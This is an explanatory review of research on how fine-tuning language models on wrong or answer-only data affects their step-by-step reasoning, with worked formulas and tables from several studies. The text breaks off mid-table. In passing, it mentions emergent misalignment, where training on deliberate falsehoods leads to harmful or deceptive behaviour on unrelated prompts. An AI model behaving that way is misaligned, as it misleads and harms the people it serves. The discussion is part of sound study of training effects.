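# How fine-tuning a language model on wrong answers affects its step-by-step reasoning on unrelated tasks

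## What is fine-tuning on wrong answers, and how is a loss of reasoning measured?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token at a time (a token is a short word, part of a longer one, a number or a punctuation mark). Developers often train a finished model a little further on examples of a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. Some of these examples may be wrong, because answer keys contain errors, a dataset that another model wrote contains that model's mistakes, and researchers sometimes add falsehoods on purpose to study the effects. Fine-tuning on wrong answers means fine-tuning in which some or all of the responses the model is trained to produce are incorrect.

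A model fine-tuned on wrong answers is expected to give more wrong answers of the same kind. The more worrying possibility is that it also reasons worse on unrelated tasks. For example, training on false chemistry answers might make it worse at working through an algebra problem. But the training examples often also leave out the working and give only an answer. This alone might lead a model to stop showing its working, and lose any benefit the working gave it, even if the answers were correct. Separating the effect of wrong answers from the effect of missing working requires being clear about what the training rewards and what to measure afterwards.

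### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a finished model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. At each position in the response, the training program looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that actually stands there, takes the logarithm and flips the sign. A token the model fully expected costs nothing; a surprising one costs a lot. These costs add up to the loss, which training tries to reduce. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional version as

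$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its response $R_i$, and $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in $R_i$. The division turns the sum into an average per token. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The losses for these tokens are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 1.02. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the three probabilities.

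In this formula, the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the response, whether the response is true or false.

The sum also leaves out the prompt. The model takes the prompt in as context but gets no push towards reproducing it. That is a convention, and people have tried others. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, count the prompt tokens too, and report that this helps most when long instructions go with brief outputs, which is roughly what a dataset of bare answers looks like. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt and response tokens separate weights and found that the conventional setting never came out best on average in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset. (Their average gain of 6.55% compares the convention with the best of 35 weightings, picked on the same benchmarks, so some of it is probably luck of the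 draw.)

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models fine-tuned on bad data, includes the response's end-of-turn token in the loss, so its models also learn when to stop. With answer-only data, where the response is just the final answer, a model learns to stop almost as soon as it starts responding.

Many experiments leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses

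$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W_0$ stays frozen, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training can change, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 32 for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. QLoRA is the same trick with the frozen weights stored at lower precision to save memory. The adapter's reach can matter to the result. One of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested barely changed under any of thirteen datasets, and they suspect that their adapter missed much of its unusual architecture. A null result of that kind may say little about the data.

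### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so it can work through a long calculation in small pieces. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) recount in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is often enough to make a model write out these steps and give better answers.

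Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought every time, usually in a marked block before the answer. The text of one such chain is called a reasoning trace, whether a model wrote it or someone put it in a training set.

### One problem, four training examples

A baker fills 4 boxes with 6 rolls each, then sells 5 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 19. A training set could present this problem in four ways:

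| | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 19 (end). Loss covers 2 tokens, none false. | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. Answer: 19 (end). Loss covers 16 tokens, none false. |
| Wrong answer | 18 (end). Loss covers 2 tokens, 1 false. | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 18. Answer: 18 (end). Loss covers 16 tokens, 2 false. |

Each number, sign, word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and "(end)" stands for the marker that closes the response. The loss excludes the question in all four cases.

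The model learns very different things from the two wrong examples. In the answer-only example, everything it learns to write is false, apart from when to stop. In the worked solution, only the two "18" tokens out of sixteen are wrong, and the second correctly copies the first, so the only real mistake is one subtraction. The rest still shows how to break up a word problem. A worked solution with an incorrect final answer is called a wrong-answer trace, and there is no obvious reason to expect training on one to have the same effect as training on a bare wrong answer.

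The table also separates the two suspected causes. The top and bottom rows differ only in whether the answer is right, while the left column differs from the right only in leaving out the working. Training only on bare wrong answers changes both at once, so it cannot show which one caused a loss of reasoning.

Anyone fine-tuning a reasoning model on a dataset without reasoning traces has to decide what to do with the block where a trace would go. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes data that contains an empty block from data that omits the block. An empty block may or may not count towards the loss. If it does, training directly rewards the model for leaving the block empty.

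### Where wrong answers come from

"Wrong answers" can mean several different kinds of data, the simplest being random label errors. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) use puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. To make an answer wrong, they swapped the roles of a random number of characters (at least one). A wrong answer to a five-person puzzle may therefore still be right about four of the people.

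A model's failed attempts contain more natural mistakes. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) collected 16 solutions to each problem from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off, then trained separately on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 incorrect ones. The data is self-generated if the model being trained also wrote the attempts. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), by contrast, a stronger model wrote the wrong-answer traces and a weaker one was trained on them, so the weaker model could pick up the stronger one's habits along with its errors.

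Other wrong answers are deliberate falsehoods, such as bad financial advice or code with security holes, which make up much of the data in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. These errors share a pattern that random label errors presumably lack. Training on deliberate falsehoods can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful or deceptive behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training data.

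Finally, an experimenter can corrupt the steps. Xie and colleagues kept the right final answer but shuffled the steps of a correct solution or replaced one step with a step from another puzzle. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of models for monitoring industrial equipment, instead attached wrong final answers to rationales that did not lead to them. Neither kind of data fits neatly into the four cells, but both are useful for testing whether the steps and the answer have to agree for the model to learn anything.

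### Measuring the reasoning that is left

A tester can measure a model's accuracy by asking for the answer immediately, or by asking for the steps first and scoring the answer that follows. Lobo and colleagues did both with each of their models. The gap between the two scores shows roughly how much writing out the steps improves accuracy, and fine-tuning can change one score without changing the other.

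Response length is the easiest measure to take, and it can reveal a large loss of visible reasoning that accuracy doesn't show. In *MathShikkha*, Ali and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned four small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, once with bare answers and once with worked solutions, all of them correct. After training on worked solutions, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 383 tokens per problem on average and scored 47.4% on held-out problems from the same collection. After training on bare answers, it wrote 23 tokens per problem and scored 49.5%, a difference in accuracy well within chance.

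The length of a response is a crude measure of reasoning because padding adds to it as much as useful steps do. For example, Lobo and colleagues quote a fine-tuned Llama model's response to a question about an eye infection, in which step after step repeats that the patient has pain and blurry vision.

For reasoning models, Twist and colleagues propose the valid reasoning rate: the share of responses that contain a complete, non-empty trace which a program can separate from the answer. They sort the failures into empty traces (the block is there with nothing in it), missing ones and truncated ones. Alongside this goes accuracy among the responses that do have valid reasoning. The pieces fit together simply. If $v$ is the valid reasoning rate, $a_1$ the accuracy with valid reasoning and $a_0$ the accuracy without it, then

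$$\text{overall accuracy} = v\,a_1 + (1-v)\,a_0$$

so a fall in $v$ can hide behind a rise in $a_0$. Here is how that might look on 200 problems. The numbers are invented.

| Invented example | With valid reasoning | Right among these | Without | Right among these | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 190 | 152 (80%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 78% |
| After, on problems like the training data | 20 | 18 (90%) | 180 | 138 (77%) | 78% |
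| After, on unfamiliar problems | 20 | 18 (90%) | 180 | 72 (40%) | 45% |

On familiar problems the model has learned to produce the answer directly, and overall accuracy does not move even though nine tenths of the reasoning has vanished. The damage only shows on an out-of-domain task, meaning one of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, where direct answering is no better than it used to be. (The example assumes that the model scored 78% on both sets beforehand.)

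Accuracy among the responses with reasoning rises from 80% to 90% in this example, but this doesn't show that the model now reasons better. It may be reasoning only on the easy problems. Fine-tuning affects which responses include reasoning, and so which responses this accuracy is measured on. When there are few such responses, the figure is hardly worth reporting, and Twist and colleagues omit it when there are ten or fewer.

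A trace that counts as valid can also contain bad reasoning. Ali and Hossain had human judges read responses from the untrained models and from those trained on worked solutions. The judges found a right answer after invalid reasoning in 15.4% of cases, and a wrong answer after sound reasoning in only 1.5%.

Lobo and colleagues adapt three tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps at all. In early termination, the tester cuts the chain of thought off partway and asks for the answer at once. In filler substitution, the tester replaces the later steps with dots. If the answer stays the same in either test, the missing steps probably had little effect on it. In paraphrasing, the tester rewords the steps. Here an unchanged answer is a good result, since it suggests that the logic mattered and the exact words did not.

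*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a harsher test. Another model makes small edits to a correct chain of thought, such as a negation or a swapped word, until it implies the opposite answer without stating it. If the tested model relies on these steps, it should give the wrong answer unless it detects the error.

None of these tests is conclusive. If we cut off the reasoning in the baker's problem after "4 × 6 = 24", a competent model will still answer 19 because it can do one subtraction without writing it down. The written subtraction was a real step in the reasoning even though the model could answer without it.

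### What a control has to match

The obvious way to measure a loss of reasoning is to test a model, fine-tune it on wrong answers and test it again. But a lower score may not be due to the wrong answers, because the fine-tuning also adds an adapter, trains the model on a narrow subject and teaches it a new response format. Even after Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary, correct datasets, all three did worse with a chain of thought on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems.

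Ali and Hossain's results show how large the error could be. On a separate set of Bangla schoolbook problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.75% before fine-tuning and 46.53% after fine-tuning on correct bare answers. If someone had instead fine-tuned it on wrong bare answers, got 45%, and compared that only with the original model, the wrong answers would seem to have caused the whole drop of almost 24 points. But correct bare answers also lowered the score by about 22 points, so the wrongness would account for less than two.

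The wrong-answer model should be compared with a matched control, which is fine-tuned on the same prompts but with correct responses in the same format. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets and also kept the settings and random seed the same. Ali and Hossain add that the training loss must cover the same tokens in both runs, since a different mask can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. The drop in reasoning performance from the original model to the control is then the effect of fine-tuning itself, and any further drop from the control to the wrong-answer model is the effect of the wrong answers. Worked solutions need their own control, because the effect of wrong answers may depend on the format.

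Fine-tuning on some other kind of harmless data is a weaker control, but better than none. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on a set of aesthetic preferences and found that 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual criteria for emergent misalignment. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. This suggests that fine-tuning on any data can produce some of the effect attributed to bad data. The paper measured misbehaviour, but the same caution applies to reasoning.

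Comparing a single pair of runs can mislead, even when the runs are well matched. When Ali and Hossain repeated one of their comparisons with a second random seed, the disadvantage of worked solutions on familiar problems was 11 points, up from 2 with the first seed. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed throughout. They also switched off the reasoning mode in the models that have one, so their results, though carefully controlled, cannot show whether reasoning traces survive training on bad data.

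Failed attempts are particularly hard to match with successful ones. In the data for *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, a problem that Qwen3-4B solved 16 times out of 16 can appear only in the correct set, and one it never solved can appear only in the incorrect set. The incorrect set is therefore larger and probably harder, so a comparison between the two can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of harder problems. A cleaner design would keep only the problems with at least one success and one failure, and use one correct and one incorrect attempt for each.

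## What do wrong answers do to a model on the task they were meant to teach?

Training a model on wrong answers to one kind of problem usually makes it worse at that kind of problem. But in one early experiment, a model improved even though every answer in its training data was wrong. Later estimates of the share of wrong answers a model can tolerate range from less than a tenth to about half.

### Training on puzzles with the roles swapped

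Xie and colleagues ran that experiment in 2024 on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Both models are now old. In their puzzles, knights tell the truth and knaves lie. In one puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that the two are the same kind.

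Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, his claim must be true, but a knight and a knave are not the same kind. If Jacob is a knave, his claim must be false, but two knaves are the same kind. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Oliver is a knight. His statement is therefore true, which makes Jacob a knave. This is consistent, because Jacob's claim is then false.

The training response for such a puzzle gave only the final answer, without any working. Xie and colleagues made the answer wrong by swapping roles at random, so the wrong answer to this puzzle might make Oliver a knave, make Jacob a knight, or do both. In the tests, a model scored on a puzzle only if it got every role right, so a model that had only memorised wrong answers like these would have gained nothing from them.

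After training with every label wrong, Llama3-8B still solved more new puzzles than before, including puzzles with more or fewer people than the ones in its training set. The gains built up slowly over repeated passes through the data.

GPT-4o-mini did not improve when Xie and colleagues trained it on five-person puzzles with every label wrong. It also got worse at other sizes, notably the easier puzzles with two, three or four people. Before training, it solved 63% of two-person puzzles, 42% of three-person puzzles and 1% of eight-person puzzles, so its accuracy had the most room to fall on the easy ones. When half of the labels or fewer were wrong, training improved its accuracy, including on puzzles of other sizes.

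Llama3-8B also trained for much longer, sometimes going through its data 50 or more times, while GPT-4o-mini went through its data only five times to save money. Because Llama3-8B improved slowly, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the models themselves rather than from the amount of training.

### Do the partly correct labels explain the gain?

Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B may have learned from the roles that the wrong labels still got right. This sounds reasonable until we count them. The number of swaps is a random draw from 1 to $N$, where $N$ is the number of people in the puzzle. If every number is equally likely, which is the natural reading, the average label has $(N+1)/2$ wrong roles. The share of roles it gets right is then

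$$1-\frac{N+1}{2N}=\frac{N-1}{2N}$$

This comes to 25% for two people, 40% for five and 44% for eight. It never reaches 50%, so tossing a coin for each person would give better labels.

The errors also favor swapping everyone's role. A fifth of the five-person labels do this, while any other particular combination of swaps appears in at most 4% of them. If Llama3-8B had learned these proportions perfectly, it would have given the exact opposite of the solution every time and scored zero, because in the tests it always wrote its most probable next token. So the correct roles can't have taught it by simple majority.

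But the labels do contain some usable information. If a label swaps both Oliver and Jacob, or neither of them, it is still right about whether they are the same kind. For any two people in a puzzle, the chance of this is

$$\frac{2N-1}{3N}$$

or 60% with five people. So the labels are mostly wrong about each person but mostly right about who is the same kind as whom. A model could learn these relationships and then rely on what it already knew about knights to decide which group tells the truth. That prior knowledge seems to be strong: after fine-tuning on correct answers, the models still solved almost no puzzles in which the rules made knights the liars. (With two people the chance is only 50%, so the idea can't explain any gain from training on two-person puzzles.)

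This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by swapping every person's role in every label. This would make every role wrong but keep the relationships between roles correct. If Llama3-8B still improved, it must have learned from the relationships.

The wrong labels may simply have taught the model how to present an answer. With no solved example in the prompt, the untuned Llama3-8B got almost no three-person puzzles right, even though random guessing would solve one in eight. Presumably it often failed to state a usable conclusion, and a wrong label shows the required format as well as a right one does. For their main result, Xie and colleagues put a solved example in the prompt, which should have reduced the problem. Models also tend to learn a format quickly, which doesn't fit the slow gains. Still, training on randomly assigned roles would have been a useful control, because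 it would teach the format but nothing about the puzzles.

### Bad advice in four subjects

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned a much stronger model, GPT-4o, on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health or law. In each set, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the responses were correct. The incorrect responses were obviously wrong in some runs and subtly wrong in others, except in coding, which had only obvious errors.

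A model fine-tuned mostly on obvious errors advised a student saving for a family to put all their money in high-risk stocks and skip the emergency fund. One fine-tuned mostly on subtle errors said that an American patent goes to whoever first invented something, which used to be the rule.

Another language model rated the answers to 50 or 100 new questions per subject as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous. The table shows the percentage of rated answers that were at least acceptable, calculated from the published counts. The paper's summary column shows 0% for several of the best runs, apparently by mistake. Where there are two figures, the first is for obvious errors and the second for subtle ones.

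| Wrong answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 97 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| 25% | 95 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| 50% | 90 | 90 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 92 / 100 |
| 75% | 70 | 42 / 94 | 44 / 78 | 59 / 90 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 / 33 | 23 / 16 | 10 / 15 |

By this measure, training on data that was half wrong lowered scores by at most 10 points, and subtle errors at that level didn't lower them at all. Scores fell steeply at higher error rates. In law, the model trained on 75% subtle errors still gave acceptable answers nine times out of ten, but at 90% subtle errors, only 15% of answers were acceptable.

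The model clearly didn't reproduce the proportion of wrong answers in its training data, since three wrong examples for every right one would then have made most of its answers wrong. GPT-4o could already answer these questions before fine-tuning, and perhaps a minority of correct examples was enough to preserve that ability. When 75% of the examples were wrong, obvious errors did more damage than subtle ones. This may be because subtly wrong responses still contain much correct material, but the model that rated the answers may also have missed some of the subtle errors.

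Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about small amounts of wrong data. They write in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but in their results section they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant, which the table supports.

The sharp drop in excellent ratings best supports the abstract's claim. Between the untuned model and the one trained on data with 10% obvious errors, these ratings fell from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law.

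However, those numbers hardly depend on how much of the data was wrong. With 50% obvious errors, they were 17, 32 and 6. If the errors were the cause, cutting them from 50% of the data to 10% should have restored many more of the excellent answers. Fine-tuning itself may have caused most of the decline, for example by replacing GPT-4o's usual thorough answers with plainer ones like those in the training set. A matched control fine-tuned only on correct answers would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't train one. Their "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

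GPT-4o's high starting scores further limit what the claimed threshold shows. The model was already close to perfect on these questions, so even flawless training data could hardly have raised its scores, and any visible change had to be a loss. Developers therefore can't use the 10–25% figure to decide how much error to accept in data that teaches a model something new. The figure is better evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that people should avoid unnecessary fine-tuning on subjects a model already handles well.

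The results are also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Ouyang and colleagues ran each combination with three random seeds, but their tables give only one figure per combination, so we can't see how much the runs varied.

### Errors in the answer and errors in the question

Li and Sen's *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the missing control, since every model trained on corrupted data has a counterpart trained on the clean version of the same data. The models are small or old (GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with half a billion, and Llama-2 with 7 billion). The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. None of these needs a long chain of steps, so the study is better evidence about learning a task from bad labels than about reasoning.

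Li and Sen corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways. For label noise, they changed the response by reversing the verdict on a review, swapping in the answer to another question, or replacing the translation with an unrelated French sentence. For example, they paired "Swimming at night is dangerous" with the French for "It's strawberry season." For the other two, they changed only the input, adding typos to about 10% of its words or grammatical mistakes to about 15%.

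Label noise did by far the most damage:

| Task and model | Untuned | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
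| Questions, Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The review scores are percentages correct. The other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer (F1) or translation (BLEU), both out of 100.

With typos or bad grammar in the input, scores stayed within three points of the clean run, except for an odd 8.5-point gain for GPT-2 on questions. Input errors probably did so little harm because Li and Sen leave the prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to give the right answer to a slightly garbled question.

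At 40% label noise, all nine combinations of task and model did worse than their clean counterparts. Yet eight of the nine did better than the untuned model, and only Qwen2 on reviews fell below where it had started. The same runs therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the comparison. (Some of the help was trivial. GPT-2's untuned score of 0.1% on a question with two possible answers shows that it wasn't answering in the expected form.)

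Some of these numbers are also quite unstable. Llama-2's score on questions fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong labels and then recovered to 73.9 with 40%, probably more because of luck than any benefit from extra errors. Results also varied widely when Li and Sen repeated Llama-2's training on reviews with three more random seeds. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, while clean training with the same seeds gave 94.0% to 94.5%. Depending on the seed, a single run could have made 40% wrong labels look harmless or ruinous.

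Which labels are wrong also matters. When Li and Sen flipped 40% of the review labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. When they instead flipped the labels of examples with a large influence on the model, it scored 75.5%, the figure in the table.

### Why the estimates disagree

A large part of the disagreement comes from how good the model was to begin with. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, developed a method for cleaning up wrong training data, and to show the need for it they also fine-tuned three models on the uncleaned data. They tried five datasets with 30%, 50% or 70% of the responses wrong. One of these, FPB, tests how well a model understands short pieces of financial text:

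| Accuracy on FPB | Untuned | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.9 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.1 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 35.6 |

Training on data in which half the answers were wrong raised the smallest model's score by almost 10 points and lowered Gemma's by 22. Gemma still scored higher than the smallest model, but the three models' scores were much closer than before. When 70% of the answers were wrong, the scores were within five points of each other. A model's earlier ability seemed to matter less as the share of wrong answers grew.

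Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, training on 30% wrong data beat the untuned model in six cases, training on 50% in two, and training on 70% in none. The smallest model accounts for four of the six successes at 30% and both at 50%. The other two successes at 30% were the larger models' gains on FPB, so starting ability doesn't fully explain the gains. Some datasets may have labelling conventions that even a capable model has to learn.

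How well each model did before training also helps explain the earlier results. Llama3-8B could solve few of the puzzles, so its accuracy could not fall far, while GPT-4o-mini could already solve many of the easy ones. Training on Ouyang and colleagues' data could hardly improve GPT-4o.

Another reason is that the same error rate can matter more when there are fewer possible wrong answers. If there are only two possible labels, flipping half the labels in the training data leaves no information about which is right. This is why, as Li and Sen note, classical methods for learning from noisy labels require an error rate below 50%. But when many wrong answers are possible, the right answer can appear less than half the time and still be more common than any single wrong one.

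The five-person puzzles show how much room this leaves. Suppose a share $s$ of the labels is wrong. The right answer then appears with probability $1-s$, and its closest rival, the label with everybody swapped, with probability $s/5$. The right answer stays ahead as long as

$$1-s>\frac{s}{5},\quad\text{or}\quad s<\frac{5}{6}$$

With half the labels wrong, the right answer still appears five times as often as the most common wrong answer, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4o-mini could learn from that data. When all the labels are wrong, the right answer never appears.

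Luo and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. FPB and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, each have three possible answers. After training with 70% wrong responses, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma kept only 43–46% of their original scores on these two datasets. They kept 57–61% on MMLU and ARC, multiple-choice tests that usually offer four options, and 74–76% on DROP, where the answer can be any number or phrase from a passage. These datasets differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

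Li and Sen's results suggest the same thing. With 40% of the training answers wrong, Qwen2 lost 37 points on classifying reviews, which have two possible labels, but only two points on translation, where the wrong sentences had nothing in common. The two scales aren't really comparable, but the difference is large.

More training data can help when wrong answers outnumber right ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on labels written by language models, cites earlier work in which models still generalised under these conditions but needed more examples. Any threshold therefore depends partly on dataset size, which ranged from 200 to 20,000 examples in the studies here.

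The length of training may also matter. Li and Sen describe earlier findings that networks learn the pattern in the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. If so, Ouyang and colleagues' results may understate the harm of longer training, because they made only one pass through the data. Xie and colleagues saw the opposite with Llama3-8B, which kept improving over many passes, but all of its training data was wrong, so there were no correct labels to learn first.

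Finally, the studies count a response as wrong whether it contains one mistake or nothing true. A five-person label with one swapped role is 80% correct, and a subtly wrong legal answer may be mostly sound, but an unrelated French sentence is useless as a translation. The percentage of wrong responses doesn't show these differences, which can be even larger when responses include reasoning steps. *Shape of Thought*, for example, found that training on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers can improve a model's reasoning.

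## Does training on bare answers damage reasoning even when the answers are right?

Training a model on correct answers can also damage its reasoning if the examples leave out the reasoning. The damage varies widely. In one experiment, training on the same correct chemistry data hardly changed one model's accuracy on school mathematics but cut another's from 96.5% to 41.4%.

### How one token can remove the whole derivation

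In the baker's problem, the right answer is 19. Suppose a reasoning model gives these probabilities to the first token of its response (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The marker that opens the reasoning block | 0.98 |
| "19" | 0.015 |
| "18" | 0.001 |
| Anything else | 0.004 |

Now we fine-tune the model on the bare answer "19". The loss on this token is −ln 0.015, or 4.2. Most of that loss comes from the model's tendency to open a reasoning block first, rather than from the arithmetic. If the model could not open a block, "19" would have a probability of 0.75 and a loss of only 0.29. So the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make the model less likely to open the block.

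A model computes these probabilities from a score $z_k$ for each possible token $k$. The loss $\ell$ on the first token changes with each score according to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for all others. For the opening marker this is 0.98, so training pushes its score down with a strength of 0.98. If the training answer were "18" instead, the push against the marker would still be 0.98. At the start of training, a bare right answer therefore discourages reasoning exactly as much as a bare wrong one.

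The next table shows how accuracy changes as training makes the model more likely to answer directly. It assumes the model gets 90% of such problems right with reasoning and 40% without. Some testers sample each token at random according to its probability, while others always take the most probable token.

| Shift in log-odds | Chance of skipping the block | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with the most probable token |
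|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 13% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 53% | 64% | 40% |
| 6 | 89% | 45% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 41% | 40% |

In the last column, accuracy drops by 50 points as soon as the model becomes more likely than not to skip the block. On a real test set, the model would reach that point at different times for different problems, so average accuracy would fall more gradually.

The model in this example can still subtract. A bare answer contains no tokens from inside a reasoning block, so the loss never directly corrects the steps there. Training could still change those steps indirectly, because the same weights produce every token. If it doesn't, the model should reason as well as before whenever it opens the block.

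In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe the same process and test it on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model. Fine-tuning on medical questions without reasoning traces lowered the model's accuracy on such questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, though it clearly still reasoned much of the time. When they used the same dataset to guide the model's own long responses, accuracy rose to 43.7%, so the answers in the data can't have been the main problem.

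### Training on a single decision

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on one-token responses to predict whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent in a conversation between several people. Qwen3-8B can respond either directly or after a reasoning trace. It is scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the two choices equal weight, although speaking is right only about 13% of the time.

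| Qwen3-8B | Deciding directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.620 | 0.367 |

Before fine-tuning, the model depended on its reasoning. It spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it reasoned first, and at 99% if it decided directly. Fine-tuning made its direct decisions much better but its reasoned ones worse, and with reasoning on it now spoke at 62% of those moments. This looks like a drift towards how the model decided directly before fine-tuning, as we'd expect if it skipped or ignored its reasoning, but we can't tell which it did from the scores alone.

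Another run by Mendi and Bent supports the first-token explanation. They kept a trace that the model had written itself in each example and trained only on the decision that followed. The resulting model still reasoned in about 99% of its responses. Training on the decision seems to suppress reasoning only when the decision comes first.

They also used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the decision from the model's internal activations before it wrote anything. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original model in reasoning mode, the probes scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 achieved using only the text of the conversation. On the fine-tuned model, the probes scored 0.997. However, they probed that model in its direct mode, where the next token had to be the decision, so a high score was almost inevitable.

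The paper presents a larger model, Qwen3-30B, as showing the same pattern, but the results only partly support this. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.713 when answering directly and 0.562 with reasoning. Its score with reasoning had risen from 0.494, so its decisions with reasoning improved, but much less than its direct ones. Both experiments tested only the task the models had trained on.

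In *GRADE* (2026), a study of models that assess the replies of AI tutors, a fine-tuned model scored 0.72 on one measure with thinking mode off and 0.22 with it on. Before fine-tuning, thinking mode had made almost no difference. With thinking mode on, the fine-tuned model left its reasoning block empty and then wrote out solutions to mathematics problems instead of the labels it had trained on. A large fall in score can therefore come from the wrong kind of output as well as from worse judgement.

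### Chemistry training without a reasoning block

Twist and colleagues tracked the valid reasoning rate of four small reasoning models during fine-tuning on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses had either an empty reasoning block or no block. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K mathematics problems and 256 programming tasks.

Each of these responses contained an explanation followed by the answer, so they were not bare answers, but the explanation was outside the reasoning block. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the block is missing or empty. A model that stopped using the block could still write some working in its visible response.

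Each cell below shows the valid reasoning rate followed by accuracy, both in percent. The results after fine-tuning are averages over two random seeds.

| Test and model | Before | Trained with no block | Trained with an empty block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 73 / 29 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 54 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | 84 / 24 | 59 / 20 | 62 / 23 |
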